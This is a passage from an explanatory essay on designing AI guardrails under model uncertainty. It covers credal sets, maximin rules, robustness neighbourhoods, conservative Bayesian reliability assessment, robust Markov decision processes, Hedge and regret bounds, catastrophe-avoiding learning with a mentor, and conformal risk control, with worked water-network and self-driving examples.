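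Unlike Bob, Ingrid can refuse without supposing that her answer is connected with the truth. In each of her distributions, Omega's choice depends on the true answers, not on what she says. She also doesn't need a detailed model of Omega, because she simply doesn't rule out any way Omega might choose the question.

The set does not protect Ingrid without the maximin rule. Under each distribution in the set, some bet looks profitable, so refusing is never the best choice. Under the one in the table, she could answer "no" every time and be right three times in four. Levi's rule for choosing with a set, as Elga describes it, permits an action only if it maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set, so it would forbid her to refuse.

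Tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, which would have rescued Bob, also earns Ingrid an average of 0.05 under every distribution in her set. She tosses the coin under the maximin rule, because mixing bets in this way is the kind of hedging preferred under Gilboa and Schmeidler's last axiom. If Omega can predict the coin, her set is wrong unless it includes ways of choosing the question that depend on the toss. With those included, every bet again has a worst case of −0.475, and she refuses to bet. So a set can leave out the truth just as a prior can. Its advantage is that Ingrid can easily specify that Omega may choose in any way at all, whereas Bob would have to list the ways and assign each a probability.

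### Elga's two bets

*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* acknowledges that a single distribution is attractive in practice because it supplies what a person needs to maximise expected payoff. A set of distributions needs a further rule before it can guide action, and Elga argues that no acceptable rule exists.

He imagines two bets on some proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. Someone offers you bet A and then, straight after your decision, bet B. You know in advance that both are coming and that you will learn nothing about H in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would reject both. A person with a single probability never does, because bet A looks good if H has a probability below 0.6 and bet B looks good if it is above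 0.4. But suppose your probability for H is anything from 0.1 to 0.8:

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bet A only | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| Bet B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If you judge each bet on its own by its worst case, you reject both and give up a certain gain.

Elga considers several ways out. One is to bet as if your probability were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. But if the evidence doesn't justify a probability of exactly 0.45, it is odd for it to justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. Another is that rejecting bet A narrows your range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that you then accept bet B. But then you would change your mind about H without any new evidence about it. Or rationality might forbid rejecting both bets in sequence, or require a plan that rules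 it out. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same consequences for her whether she has just rejected bet A or never heard of it, so he thinks rejecting it can't be irrational in one case and fine in the other.

Levi accepted the conclusion that Elga finds absurd, holding that nobody has to make two separate decisions as if the same probability governed both. Elga concedes that he has no further argument against someone who finds it reasonable to reject both bets. Other philosophers reply that a person with imprecise beliefs can choose one precise probability to act on. This would avoid the loss, but a guardrail that did it would again rely on a single prior when it needed the set.

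Looking ahead gives a better defense of the maximin rule. Suppose you have accepted bet A. Adding bet B then changes your worst case from −5 to a certain 5, so you will take it. If you know this when you are offered bet A, you compare a certain 5 with the 0 you would get by rejecting it, and you accept. You don't have to change your beliefs or commit to a plan. Sally also makes the same choice in both of her situations, because without bet A in hand she rejects bet B in each. This defense depends on knowing that bet B is coming and on beliefs staying fixed between the bets. New evidence can undermine it because of how sets are updated.

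Elga also limits his argument to perfectly rational agents. He notes that theories such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's may instead describe how a less than ideal agent should act, in which case his argument doesn't apply to them. Engineers who can't list everything that might go wrong with a water network are less than ideal agents, and so is any guardrail they build.

His bets still expose a weakness in guardrails that check one action at a time. Raising the pressure and opening a relief valve might each exceed the limit alone, under different members of the set, yet be safe together under every member. A guardrail that checks them separately will block both. To avoid this, it has to evaluate whole plans, and there are far more plans than single actions. Ten yes-or-no decisions already give 1,024 plans.

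## How large must the set be, and who decides?

A guardrail that uses a credal set doesn't need an exact weight for the trapped world, but someone still has to choose the set's bounds. With a weight anywhere from 0 to 0.1, the pressure rise fails the 1% specification. If the engineer had chosen 0 to 0.04, it would have passed. There are no data on hidden corrosion to settle which range is right. Watson and Holmes describe the same difficulty in robust Bayesian statistics, where the analyst has to choose a neighbourhood of models that covers the plausible errors and is still easy to specify and compute with.

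### Three thresholds for one action

The simplest construction is an interval for each weight. If the trapped world has weight *w*, the probability of harm is 0.001 + 0.199*w*, which stays within 0.01 as long as

*w* ≤ (0.01 − 0.001) ÷ 0.199 = 0.045

So the action passes if the set caps the trapped world at 4.5%, and fails if the cap is any higher.

This assumes that one of the two worlds is the true one. An engineer who doubts that can use a contamination neighbourhood, which contains every mixture of the form

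(1 − ε) × the model's distribution + ε × some other distribution

where ε is the share of belief withheld from the model. If the other distribution can be anything, the worst one makes harm certain. Around the predictive probability of 0.00299, the upper probability of harm is then (1 − ε) × 0.00299 + ε. This stays within the limit as long as

ε ≤ (0.01 − 0.00299) ÷ (1 − 0.00299) = 0.0070

So the engineer has to be at least 99.3% sure of the model before the action can pass, and few people who model city water networks would claim to be that sure.

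Allowing arbitrary contamination also raises the upper probability of harm to at least ε for every option, so if ε is above 1%, the guardrail forbids even leaving the pressure alone. Watson and Holmes note that statisticians usually restrict the contaminating distributions, for example to those with a single peak. If the engineers allow only mixtures of the safe and trapped worlds, the worst contaminant has a harm probability of 0.2, and ε can be as high as 0.00701 ÷ 0.19701, or 3.6%. The trapped world's probability is then 3.6% plus 1% of the remaining 96.4%, which matches the earlier cap of 4.5%.

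A KL ball contains every distribution *P* for which KL(*P*, model) is at most some radius. Among all distributions that give harm a probability of 0.01, the closest to the model changes that probability and keeps everything else in proportion, so the calculation needs only two outcomes:

0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.00299) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.99701) ≈ 0.0051 nats

The action passes if the radius is at most 0.0051. (With the two distributions the other way round, the figure is 0.0034, so a radius means little unless its author also states the direction.)

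One way to interpret a radius of 0.0051 nats is to calculate how long the data would take to expose an error of that size. If the true probability of harm were 0.01, the expected evidence against the model would reach odds of 20 to 1 after about 590 pressure rises, about six of which would have hurt somebody. The engineers therefore can't use experience to check whether the radius is large enough until the harm has happened.

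The trapped world is 0.66 nats from the model, 130 times the largest radius at which the action is still approved. A set that approves the action must exclude the trapped world under any measure of distance, not just KL divergence, because any set that includes a distribution with a 20% chance of harm has an upper probability of harm of at least 20%. The credal set protects the city only if its designers made it large enough to include the danger, just as a single prior must give the danger enough weight.

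The constructions also differ in which distributions they can include. Suppose the model puts a main's burst pressure at exactly 10 bar, and the controller is set to run it at 8. The model gives a burst zero probability, and so does every distribution in a KL ball of any radius around it, because a distribution that allows the burst has infinite divergence from the model. A Wasserstein ball can include such a distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one into the other. Moving 1% of the probability from 10 bar to 8 gives a distance of 0.02 bar, so a ball of that radius gives a burst an upper probability of 1%. This makes sense if the model's errors are mostly small errors in a measured quantity, but less sense for a valve wired backwards, which has no natural distance from a valve wired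 correctly.

Whoever sets ε can work out that an ε of 0.70% allows the pressure rise and 0.71% blocks it. If the network operator chooses ε after seeing the proposal, the set adds little protection. It would be better for someone who doesn't profit from approval to set ε before anyone knows which actions depend on it.

### A penalty instead of a boundary

A ball treats a distribution just inside its boundary as fully credible and ignores one just outside. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted ideas from control engineering to macroeconomics, also developed a version without a boundary. It considers every distribution but charges for distance from the model:

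value of an action = the minimum, over all distributions *P*, of [expected utility under *P* + λ × KL(*P*, model)]

One can picture an opponent who picks *P* to make the action look bad and loses λ units of utility for each nat of divergence. If λ is very large, the penalty deters the opponent from diverging, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A small λ means the decision maker greatly fears misspecification.

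The minimum has an exact solution. The worst *P* multiplies the model's probability for each outcome by exp(−utility ÷ λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the water example, the pressure rise has a utility of 1 without a harm and −49 with one, so the opponent multiplies the odds of harm by exp(50 ÷ λ):

| λ | Probability of harm under the worst *P* | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.003 | 0.85 |
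| 50 | 0.008 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.022 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.064 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.31 | −2.65 |

Leaving the pressure alone is worth 0, so the controller acts if λ is above about 16. The formula does not determine whether λ should be 50 or 10. λ is measured in utility per nat, so a setting that suits one decision may not suit another. With λ at 50, a potential loss of 50 multiplies the odds of harm by 2.7, but a potential loss of 500 multiplies them by 22,000.

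Hansen and Sargent's formula starts from one model. Engineers often have several and doubt all of them, which is the case that Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, analyse. They call models with a scientific motivation "structured". All other distributions are "unstructured", and their only purpose is to represent ways in which the structured models might be wrong. In its most tractable form, which Hansen and Sargent proposed in 2020, the criterion is

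value of an action = the minimum, over all *P*, of [expected utility under *P* + λ × KL(*P*, the nearest structured model)]

This is the same as applying the penalty formula to each structured model separately and taking the lowest result. The set of structured models represents doubt about which of them is right, and λ represents doubt about whether any of them is. When λ is infinite, the criterion becomes the maximin rule over the structured models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a person who uses that rule neutral towards misspecification, because they know the models may all be wrong but don't let that affect their choice.

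The two doubts together can change the controller's decision when neither does alone. The controller acts under the maximin rule when the trapped world's weight is capped at 0.07. It also acts when it starts from the single prior with λ at 50, as the table above shows. But with the whole range of weights and λ at 50, the value is −0.27 and the controller leaves the pressure alone.

Their justification begins with unanimity. One action is clearly better than another if it ranks higher under every structured model, with that model's penalty included. This often leaves two actions unranked, so somebody who has to choose needs a complete ranking, and the criterion completes it cautiously. As with Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the axioms describe a kind of preference but don't determine which λ or which structured models an engineer should have. The KL penalty also has the same limitation as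 the KL ball. If all the structured models give an outcome probability zero, the penalty for considering it is infinite, so the controller ignores it for every positive λ.

### When a tiny neighbourhood allows any conclusion

The calculations so far put a neighbourhood around a finished prediction. The engineers could instead put one around the prior and the likelihood, and update every member by Bayes' rule. The resulting set can be far wider than the neighbourhood they started with.

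Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan called this problem brittleness in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015). They counted two models as close if the models give nearly the same probability to every event (closeness in total variation) or agree on a finite list of averages. Bayesian inference is robust to small changes in this sense when there are finitely many possible outcomes. But they found that with continuous data, an arbitrarily small change to a model and prior can lead to almost any posterior conclusion, even with a large amount of data.

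Suppose a sensor reports one of a million equally likely values in both the safe world and the trapped world, so its reading gives no evidence about corrosion. It reports 0.482913. If we alter the safe world by moving its one-in-a-million probability for that value to the next value along, no event's probability changes by more than a millionth. But the observed reading now has zero likelihood in the safe world, so the posterior of the trapped world jumps from 1% to 100%. Altering the trapped world in the same way instead sends its posterior to zero. A neighbourhood with a radius of one millionth therefore contains models that lead to opposite conclusions, and a finer sensor would produce the same effect with an even smaller radius.

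A guardrail that takes the worst case over the whole neighbourhood always has to consider the alteration that fits the data actually observed. It can't dismiss that alteration on the grounds that nobody would hold such a model. That objection is a good one for a statistician who worries about accidental errors, because the alteration works only if somebody chooses it after seeing the reading. If they had chosen it beforehand, it would have mattered once in a million times.

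Another reply is to define closeness differently. Suppose a model counts as close only if its probability for each outcome is within 1% of the original model's. After one reading, replacing the original with a close model can then change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of at most 1.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 2%. This removes the brittleness for small samples, but after 200 independent readings the replacement can still change the odds by a factor of about 55. Learning requires many small pieces of evidence to add up to a large change in the posterior, and small errors in the likelihood add up in the same way.

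Watson and Holmes avoid the problem by drawing the neighbourhood around the posterior, after the data are in. In the machine example, the posterior settles on theory A and the earlier guardrails all end up approving the machine. But a KL ball around theory A's forecast of 0.0001 with a radius of more than 0.0014 nats has an upper probability of harm above the limit of 0.001, so a guardrail that uses it keeps refusing the machine however many runs favour theory A. This holds even if the ball doesn't contain the truth, which is 0.036 nats away. However, the guardrail would also refuse a machine whose harm probability really is 0.0001, and with a fixed radius no amount of data would change that.

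### Fixing only the beliefs an assessor can defend

Assessors of safety-critical systems have a more concrete way of choosing a set, called conservative Bayesian inference. They state only the few prior beliefs that the evidence supports. The set contains every prior consistent with those beliefs, and the assessors use the one that gives the least favourable answer after testing.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to self-driving cars. The unknown is the probability of a fatality per mile. The developers aim for a rate *g* that is a hundredth of the human one, and before road testing the assessor has confidence θ that they have achieved it. The assessor also accepts that the probability cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. Road testing has to support only the weaker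 claim that the rate is at most *p*, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, but after *n* miles without a fatality it is easy to find the worst one. The probability of such a record is (1 − rate)ⁿ, so it falls as the rate rises. The weight θ belongs somewhere at or below *g*. It supports the claim least if it all sits exactly at *g*, where a clean record is least likely. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above *g*, and it does the most damage just above *p*, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then

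θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives, very nearly,

*n* = [ln 19 + ln((1 − θ) ÷ θ)] ÷ (*p* − *g*)

The cars need 69 million miles without a fatality if θ is 0.9, and 476 million if θ is 0.1. A RAND Corporation study that used no prior beliefs arrived at 275 million. So the conservative method isn't always the most demanding, but its answer varies sevenfold with θ, and the assessor has to defend θ with other evidence, such as the record of similar systems that passed similar checks.

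The floor matters much more once a death has occurred. To support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the classical method requires 243 million miles, a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion, and the conservative method, with θ at 0.9, requires 3.88 billion. The conservative figure is so high because the worst prior puts the favourable weight at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where even one death is extremely unlikely. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the same formula would require only about 2.2 billion miles.

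Partial beliefs can also produce odd results when engineers transfer them. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million clean miles in one city, and the company wants to use them in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the cars need no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, they need 19 million clean miles there. If the assessor is 80% confident, they need about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required. This happens because the strong belief about the developers' goal applied only to the first city, and the comparison between cities is a weaker substitute.

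A prior that is conservative for one question may be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the expected fatality rate differs from the worst prior for confidence in a bound, and that using either one for the other question gives results that are too favourable. A guardrail therefore can't use a single "cautious prior" for every question.

### How much the undefended details matter

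Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general version for software that acts only on demand, such as a system that shuts down a reactor. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and states how likely each interval is. They then ask how likely the software is to handle the next *m* demands, given that it has already handled *k* without failing.

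They first show that, for any prior, the answer is the same as if the whole weight of each interval sat at one point inside it. This reduces a search over infinitely many priors to a search over a few positions *x*ᵢ, with the weights *p*ᵢ fixed:

probability of success = [the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ)ᵐ⁺ᵏ] ÷ [the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ)ᵏ]

Prior weight does the most harm to the forecast at an intermediate failure probability, *y*. Software that fails often would have failed the tests already, so its weight nearly vanishes from both sums, while software that almost never fails can only improve the forecast. In the worst prior, the weight in each interval therefore sits as close to *y* as possible, which is the upper end for intervals below *y*, the lower end for intervals above it, and *y* itself for the interval that contains it.

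In one example, the requirement is a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands. Under a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the weights this prior gives to the intervals from 0 to 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and from 10⁻⁴ to 1. The number of failure-free demands needed rises to 46,861. The worst prior with those weights puts 99.99% of its weight at a failure probability of roughly one in 4,200, which is low enough for a system to pass many tests but too high to meet the requirement. Other choices for the middle boundary give about 39,000 to 40,000 demands. The smooth shape of the uniform prior, which an assessor may have chosen only for convenience, therefore reduced the number of demands needed by roughly nine-tenths.

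The method gives no useful result when the assessor states too few beliefs. For example, if the assessor specifies only two intervals and the software has failed once, the conservative probability of future success is zero, however many demands the software has handled since. Salako and Muhammad don't regard this as excessive caution, because the stated beliefs are compatible with software that almost always fails. The remedy is for the assessor to gather more evidence before testing.

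All these calculations also assume that the tests are independent, with the same failure probability each time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, ask what happens if the assessor slightly doubts this. Their example uses a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors applied to the hardwired backup protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. They assign a 5% probability to one failure making another more likely, and 5% to it making another less likely.

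As the system passes more tests, the conservative confidence that it meets the target rises at first, then peaks and falls towards zero, while the confidence of an assessor who never doubted independence approaches 100%. A simplified example shows why. The conservative assessor gives 90% weight to the possibility that the system meets the target, with independent failures and a failure probability of 0.00005. Another 5% goes to the possibility that it misses the target, with independent failures and a failure probability of 0.0002. The last 5% goes to the possibility that it has the same failure probability of 0.0002 but its tests are perfectly linked, so that if it passes one, it passes them all.

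| Tests without a failure | Confidence that the system meets the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 91% |
| 50,000 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 11% |

Even a good system would probably fail at least once in 100,000 independent tests, so a perfect record begins to suggest a problem with the testing. Perhaps the tests are all easy, or the failure-detection equipment is broken. Without the linked 5%, the confidence after 50,000 tests would be above 99.9%. Salako and Zhao prove that the fall to zero occurs for any positive weight on positive dependence, given a continuous prior over failure probabilities. Their preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor also gives some weight to the software having no faults. Doubts about negative dependence, where a failure makes the next one less likely, had no noticeable effect.

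### Sets in plans with many steps

A controller usually takes many actions, and each changes the situation for the next. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, a list of states and actions with a probability for each transition between states. A robust Markov decision process replaces each probability with a set of possible values, and the controller looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. When the sets are intervals, the probabilities still have to add up to 1, which can narrow the intervals. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Because the second probability is at most 0.4, the first must be at least 0.6.

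Finding the best policy is feasible if the sets are convex and "rectangular". Sets are rectangular if the worst case for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others. The computer can then work backwards from the end of the plan and solve a small problem at each step, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Badings and colleagues report that without rectangularity the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

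Rectangularity often misrepresents what the engineers believe. Suppose a plan raises the pressure in an old main and then in a new one. If the soil is acidic, the old main has a 0.9% chance of harming somebody and the new one has none. If the soil is alkaline, these figures are reversed. The plan's total risk is 0.9% in either soil, which is within the limit. A rectangular set lets the soil be acidic for the first step and alkaline for the second, so the upper probability is 1.8% and the guardrail blocks the plan. The error is on the safe side, because the rectangular set contains the original one, but the guardrail blocks useful actions because of a combination of soils that can't happen.

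A related choice is whether to treat the unknown probabilities as fixed or let an imagined opponent change them at every step. A hidden fault in the pipes suggests treating them as fixed, while a person who reacts to the controller suggests letting them change.

Many solution methods also assume that engineers know which transitions are possible and are unsure only of their probabilities. The set then excludes the backwards valve, because the model has no transition for what the valve does. A multiple-environment Markov decision process relaxes this assumption by listing several complete models, each with its own possible transitions. The list could include the safe and trapped worlds, but it would include a world with the valve reversed only if somebody thought to add it.

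*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) combines these ideas in a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. The robot's Markov model has an interval for each uncertain rate. For events that recur, such as failed cleaning attempts, the robot starts from a range of priors and updates all of them. Catastrophic damage is too rare for that, so the designers specify only partial beliefs, as in conservative Bayesian inference. They are about 88% confident that the damage rate is below a figure between 1 and 2 in 100 million, and about 98% confident that it is below ten times that figure.

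Before each attempt, the robot checks which plans for the remaining chains keep the probability of mission failure within 5% and use no more energy than it has left. Among those, it picks a plan that cleans the most chains. At the third of six chains, all eight plans passed the check before the first attempt, seven before the second, and five before the third attempt, which succeeded. Each additional remaining chain doubles the number of plans and roughly doubles the computing time. The designers' confidence figures for the damage rate have to come from outside the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting them from structured surveys of experts or comparison with similar past projects.

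## Can a guarantee do without a model of the world?

Every remedy so far requires someone to put the danger into the model, whether as a hypothesis, a range of weights or a neighbourhood around a prediction. An agnostic guarantee avoids this requirement. It guarantees that a learner will do nearly as well as the best member of a given class, without assuming that the class contains the truth. For example, a learner that starts with 100 forecasting rules, all of them wrong, is still guaranteed to make few more errors than the best of them.

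### Hedge

The standard algorithm is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. A learner has *N* strategies and plays *T* rounds. In each round it picks a strategy at random, using a set of weights, and then finds out what loss, between 0 and 1, every strategy would have had. The weights are

weight of a strategy ∝ exp(−η × its total loss so far)

where η is again a learning rate. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, point out that these weights are the Bayesian posterior if η is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to the data.

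The learner's regret is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the single best strategy. For Hedge,

regret ≤ (ln *N*) ÷ η + η*T* ÷ 8

The first term falls as the learner reacts faster to losses, and the second rises. Setting η to √(8 ln *N* ÷ *T*) makes them equal and gives

regret ≤ √(*T* ln *N* ÷ 2)

which matches the known lower limit on worst-case regret. With 100 strategies and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.06 and the regret is at most about 152 units, or 0.015 per round. The proof makes no assumption about what produces the losses.

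Hedge needs the slow learning rate. Suppose a learner instead always follows the strategy with the lowest loss so far. If one strategy has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the learner loses 1 unit in every round after the first. After 10,000 rounds it has lost about 10,000 units, while each strategy has lost only about 5,000. On data from a fixed distribution, however, following the leader usually does better than Hedge. De Rooij and colleagues designed FlipFlop, an algorithm that alternates between the two approaches and stays within a constant factor of the better guarantee.

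Gelb's coin with runs of doubling length, which kept misleading a Bayesian, shows how an agnostic guarantee depends on the strategies available. Suppose Hedge has two strategies, "always heads" and "always tails". In the first 1,023 flips the better one, "always tails", makes 341 errors, and Hedge is guaranteed to make at most about 360 on average. Adding a third strategy, "repeat the last outcome", which makes at most ten errors, lowers that limit to about 34. The lower limit doesn't require anyone to believe that the coin repeats itself, but it does require someone to include the strategy.

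### When the best strategy is dangerous

If all 100 strategies for running a water network hurt somebody in 5% of rounds, a learner with zero regret hurts somebody 500 times in 10,000 rounds. If "leave the pressure alone" is added to the list, the learner is compared with a harmless strategy, but the guarantee still allows 152 harms when each harm counts as one unit of loss.

Giving harm more weight doesn't help, because the bound applies to losses between 0 and 1. In the water example, a pressure rise gains 1 unit of utility and a harm loses 50, so one unit of Hedge's loss is worth 50 units of utility. The bound of 152 then becomes about 7,600 units, while 10,000 harmless pressure rises would gain only 10,000. If a harm loses 500 units, the bound is about 76,000, which is too large to be useful to the engineers. An agnostic guarantee is therefore weakest for specifications about rare disasters.

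### How the world would have responded

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) showed in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that a learner can make its later losses unavoidable and still have zero regret. In their example, one first action makes every later loss 1, whatever the learner does next, and any other first action makes every later loss 0. A learner that starts with the bad action loses in every later round but has no regret, because regret compares each choice with the alternatives at that moment, which are all equally bad by then. A pressure rise that cracks a main on the first day would have the same effect.

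Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret instead, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by following another strategy from the start. No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment, because the bad first action can't be identified in advance. Their partial repair, for environments where an action's effects wear off after a fixed number of rounds, is to have the learner repeat each action for a batch of rounds and evaluate it by its average loss. For the standard algorithm Exp3, with two actions, 10,000 rounds and effects that last one extra round, the best batch length is about 16 and the bound on policy regret is about 1,900. The repair doesn't apply to a cracked main, because the crack doesn't wear off.

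Hedge also requires the learner's random choices to stay secret. Suppose Bob uses Hedge to choose between "yes", "no" and refusing to bet, and Omega can foresee each choice. When Bob bets, Omega usually asks a question whose answer is the opposite of his, so Hedge records that the opposite answer would have won. Over many rounds, "yes" and "no" each seem to earn about 0.05 per round, against 0 for refusing. Hedge therefore favours betting, and Bob loses an average of 0.475 each time he bets.

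### Harm that cannot be averaged away

A learner that risks a catastrophe with probability 0.001 in each round has an average loss of only 0.001, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds is about 0.005%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, rather than adding up losses as ordinary regret does. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and the goal is for its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero.

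The paper proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The agent can succeed if advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar situations, and if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be learnable if catastrophes were impossible. The agent doesn't need a prior over worlds, but it still relies on realizability, because its hypothesis class must contain the mentor's policy.

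*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions have permanent effects. In its example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). The agent cannot work out which is which by reasoning. Some earlier guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the agent only with what was still achievable after its mistakes, so an agent in Hell counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues place the reward guarantee of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent in this group.

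Their own guarantee compares the agent's whole history with the history the mentor would have had from the same start. The average regret per step goes to zero, but the bound on it shrinks slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on total regret after *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 2). With ten numbers, halving the bound on the average takes about four million times as many steps.

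### Why agnostic learning is hard for agents

Hedge uses the loss that every strategy would have had in every round, but an agent normally sees only the result of what it did. Exp3, which works with this limited feedback, has a regret bound of √(7*TN* ln *N*). For 100 strategies and 10,000 rounds, that is about 5,700, compared with 152 for Hedge.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) summarise how the difficulty grows in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*:

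| Problem | Difficulty of an agnostic guarantee |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning (predicting labels from examples) | Often takes too much computation, even where the realizable version is easy |
| Bandits (repeated choices with feedback only on the chosen action) | Feasible for a small number of policies, hopeless for a large finite class, and impossible for some infinite ones |
| Reinforcement learning (actions also change the situation) | Usually takes too much data, except in very simple problems |

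In supervised learning, one set of labelled examples can be used to score every hypothesis, but in reinforcement learning, a record of one policy is little help in evaluating another that would have acted differently. For example, if a plan has 30 steps with two possible actions at each, an agent acting at random will match all of a given policy's actions about once in a billion runs.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, restate a known lower bound. For some policy classes, getting within ε of the best policy takes a number of runs proportional to at least

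(the smallest of *A*ᴴ, the number of policies, and *S* × *A*) ÷ ε²

where *A* is the number of actions, *H* the number of steps and *S* the number of states. In a large system all three quantities can be enormous.

Other classes are much easier. If each policy departs from a default action in only one state, the number of runs grows roughly with *H*³, which is 27,000 for 30 steps. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to a class's "spanning capacity", the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. With a simulator that can start from any state, a class can be learned with a reasonable amount of data exactly when its spanning capacity is small. An agent that must start each run from the beginning may need far more data, even when the spanning capacity is small.

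Weaker simulators are often not enough. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) found in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that agnostic learning remains intractable in general if the agent can only return to states it has already visited, or if it can only start from a varied sample of states. They give an efficient method that uses both kinds of access, for environments in which a small number of hidden states generate everything the agent observes.

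Engineers can't reset a city to an earlier state, so this kind of access has to come from a simulator. But a simulator is a world model, and the resulting policy is only known to be good in the simulated city. Kosoy and Pathak respond by changing the problem to "robust bandits", in which each hypothesis describes only part of the environment and an adversary chooses the rest.

### Conformal prediction

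Conformal methods aim only to limit how often something goes wrong, whatever model made the prediction. Suppose a model forecasts the pressure in a main, and engineers have 19 past forecasts with the true pressures. They rank the 19 errors by size and find that the 18th smallest is 0.4 bar. From then on they report each forecast as a range of plus or minus 0.4 bar. If the next case is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The range misses the true pressure only if the new error is larger than the 18th smallest old one, which happens at most two times in 20, or 10% of the time.

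A bad model widens the range but doesn't invalidate the 10%. This is a large advantage for a guardrail, because errors in the model make it less useful but not less safe.

Conformal risk control extends the method to any loss that has an upper limit *B* and never increases as engineers make a threshold stricter. They choose the most permissive threshold for which

(total loss on *n* past cases + *B*) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

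and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. Suppose a guardrail gives each proposed action a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Count a loss of 1 if an action goes ahead and hurts somebody, and 0 otherwise. With 999 past cases and a 1% limit, the engineers can use the most permissive threshold that would have let through no more than nine harmful actions.

The limit applies to all proposals, including blocked ones. With a limit of 1%, if the guardrail allows only a tenth of proposals, up to 10% of the actions it allows may hurt somebody. A low limit also requires many past cases. Even if none of them was harmful, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 and a limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999. Somebody has to know what the action in each case did or would have done. If the engineers find out by raising the pressure 99 times in the trapped world, they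 will hurt somebody about 20 times.

### When the agent changes its own data

The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the past cases and the next one wouldn't change their joint probability. An agent can easily violate this assumption, because its actions affect which situations come next, and a new threshold may lead it to propose different actions from those in the record.

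Searching for valuable actions also breaks exchangeability, because the search tends to pick actions that the guardrail wrongly allows. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, a record of random proposals would easily satisfy a 1% limit, but the controller that searched for value chose a dangerous action 63% of the time.

Online versions drop the assumption and adjust the threshold during use. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a rule of this type in 2021. Adapted to a guardrail, it is

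new strictness = old strictness + γ × (loss − α)

Suppose strictness starts at 0, the guardrail blocks everything at 1 or above, γ is 0.1 and α is 1%. Each harm raises strictness by 0.099 and each harmless round lowers it by 0.001. Strictness can't reach 1.1, because it rises only after a harm and no harm occurs once it is at 1 or above. Adding up the changes over 10,000 rounds shows that at most 110 of them can end in harm, even if an opponent picks the actions.

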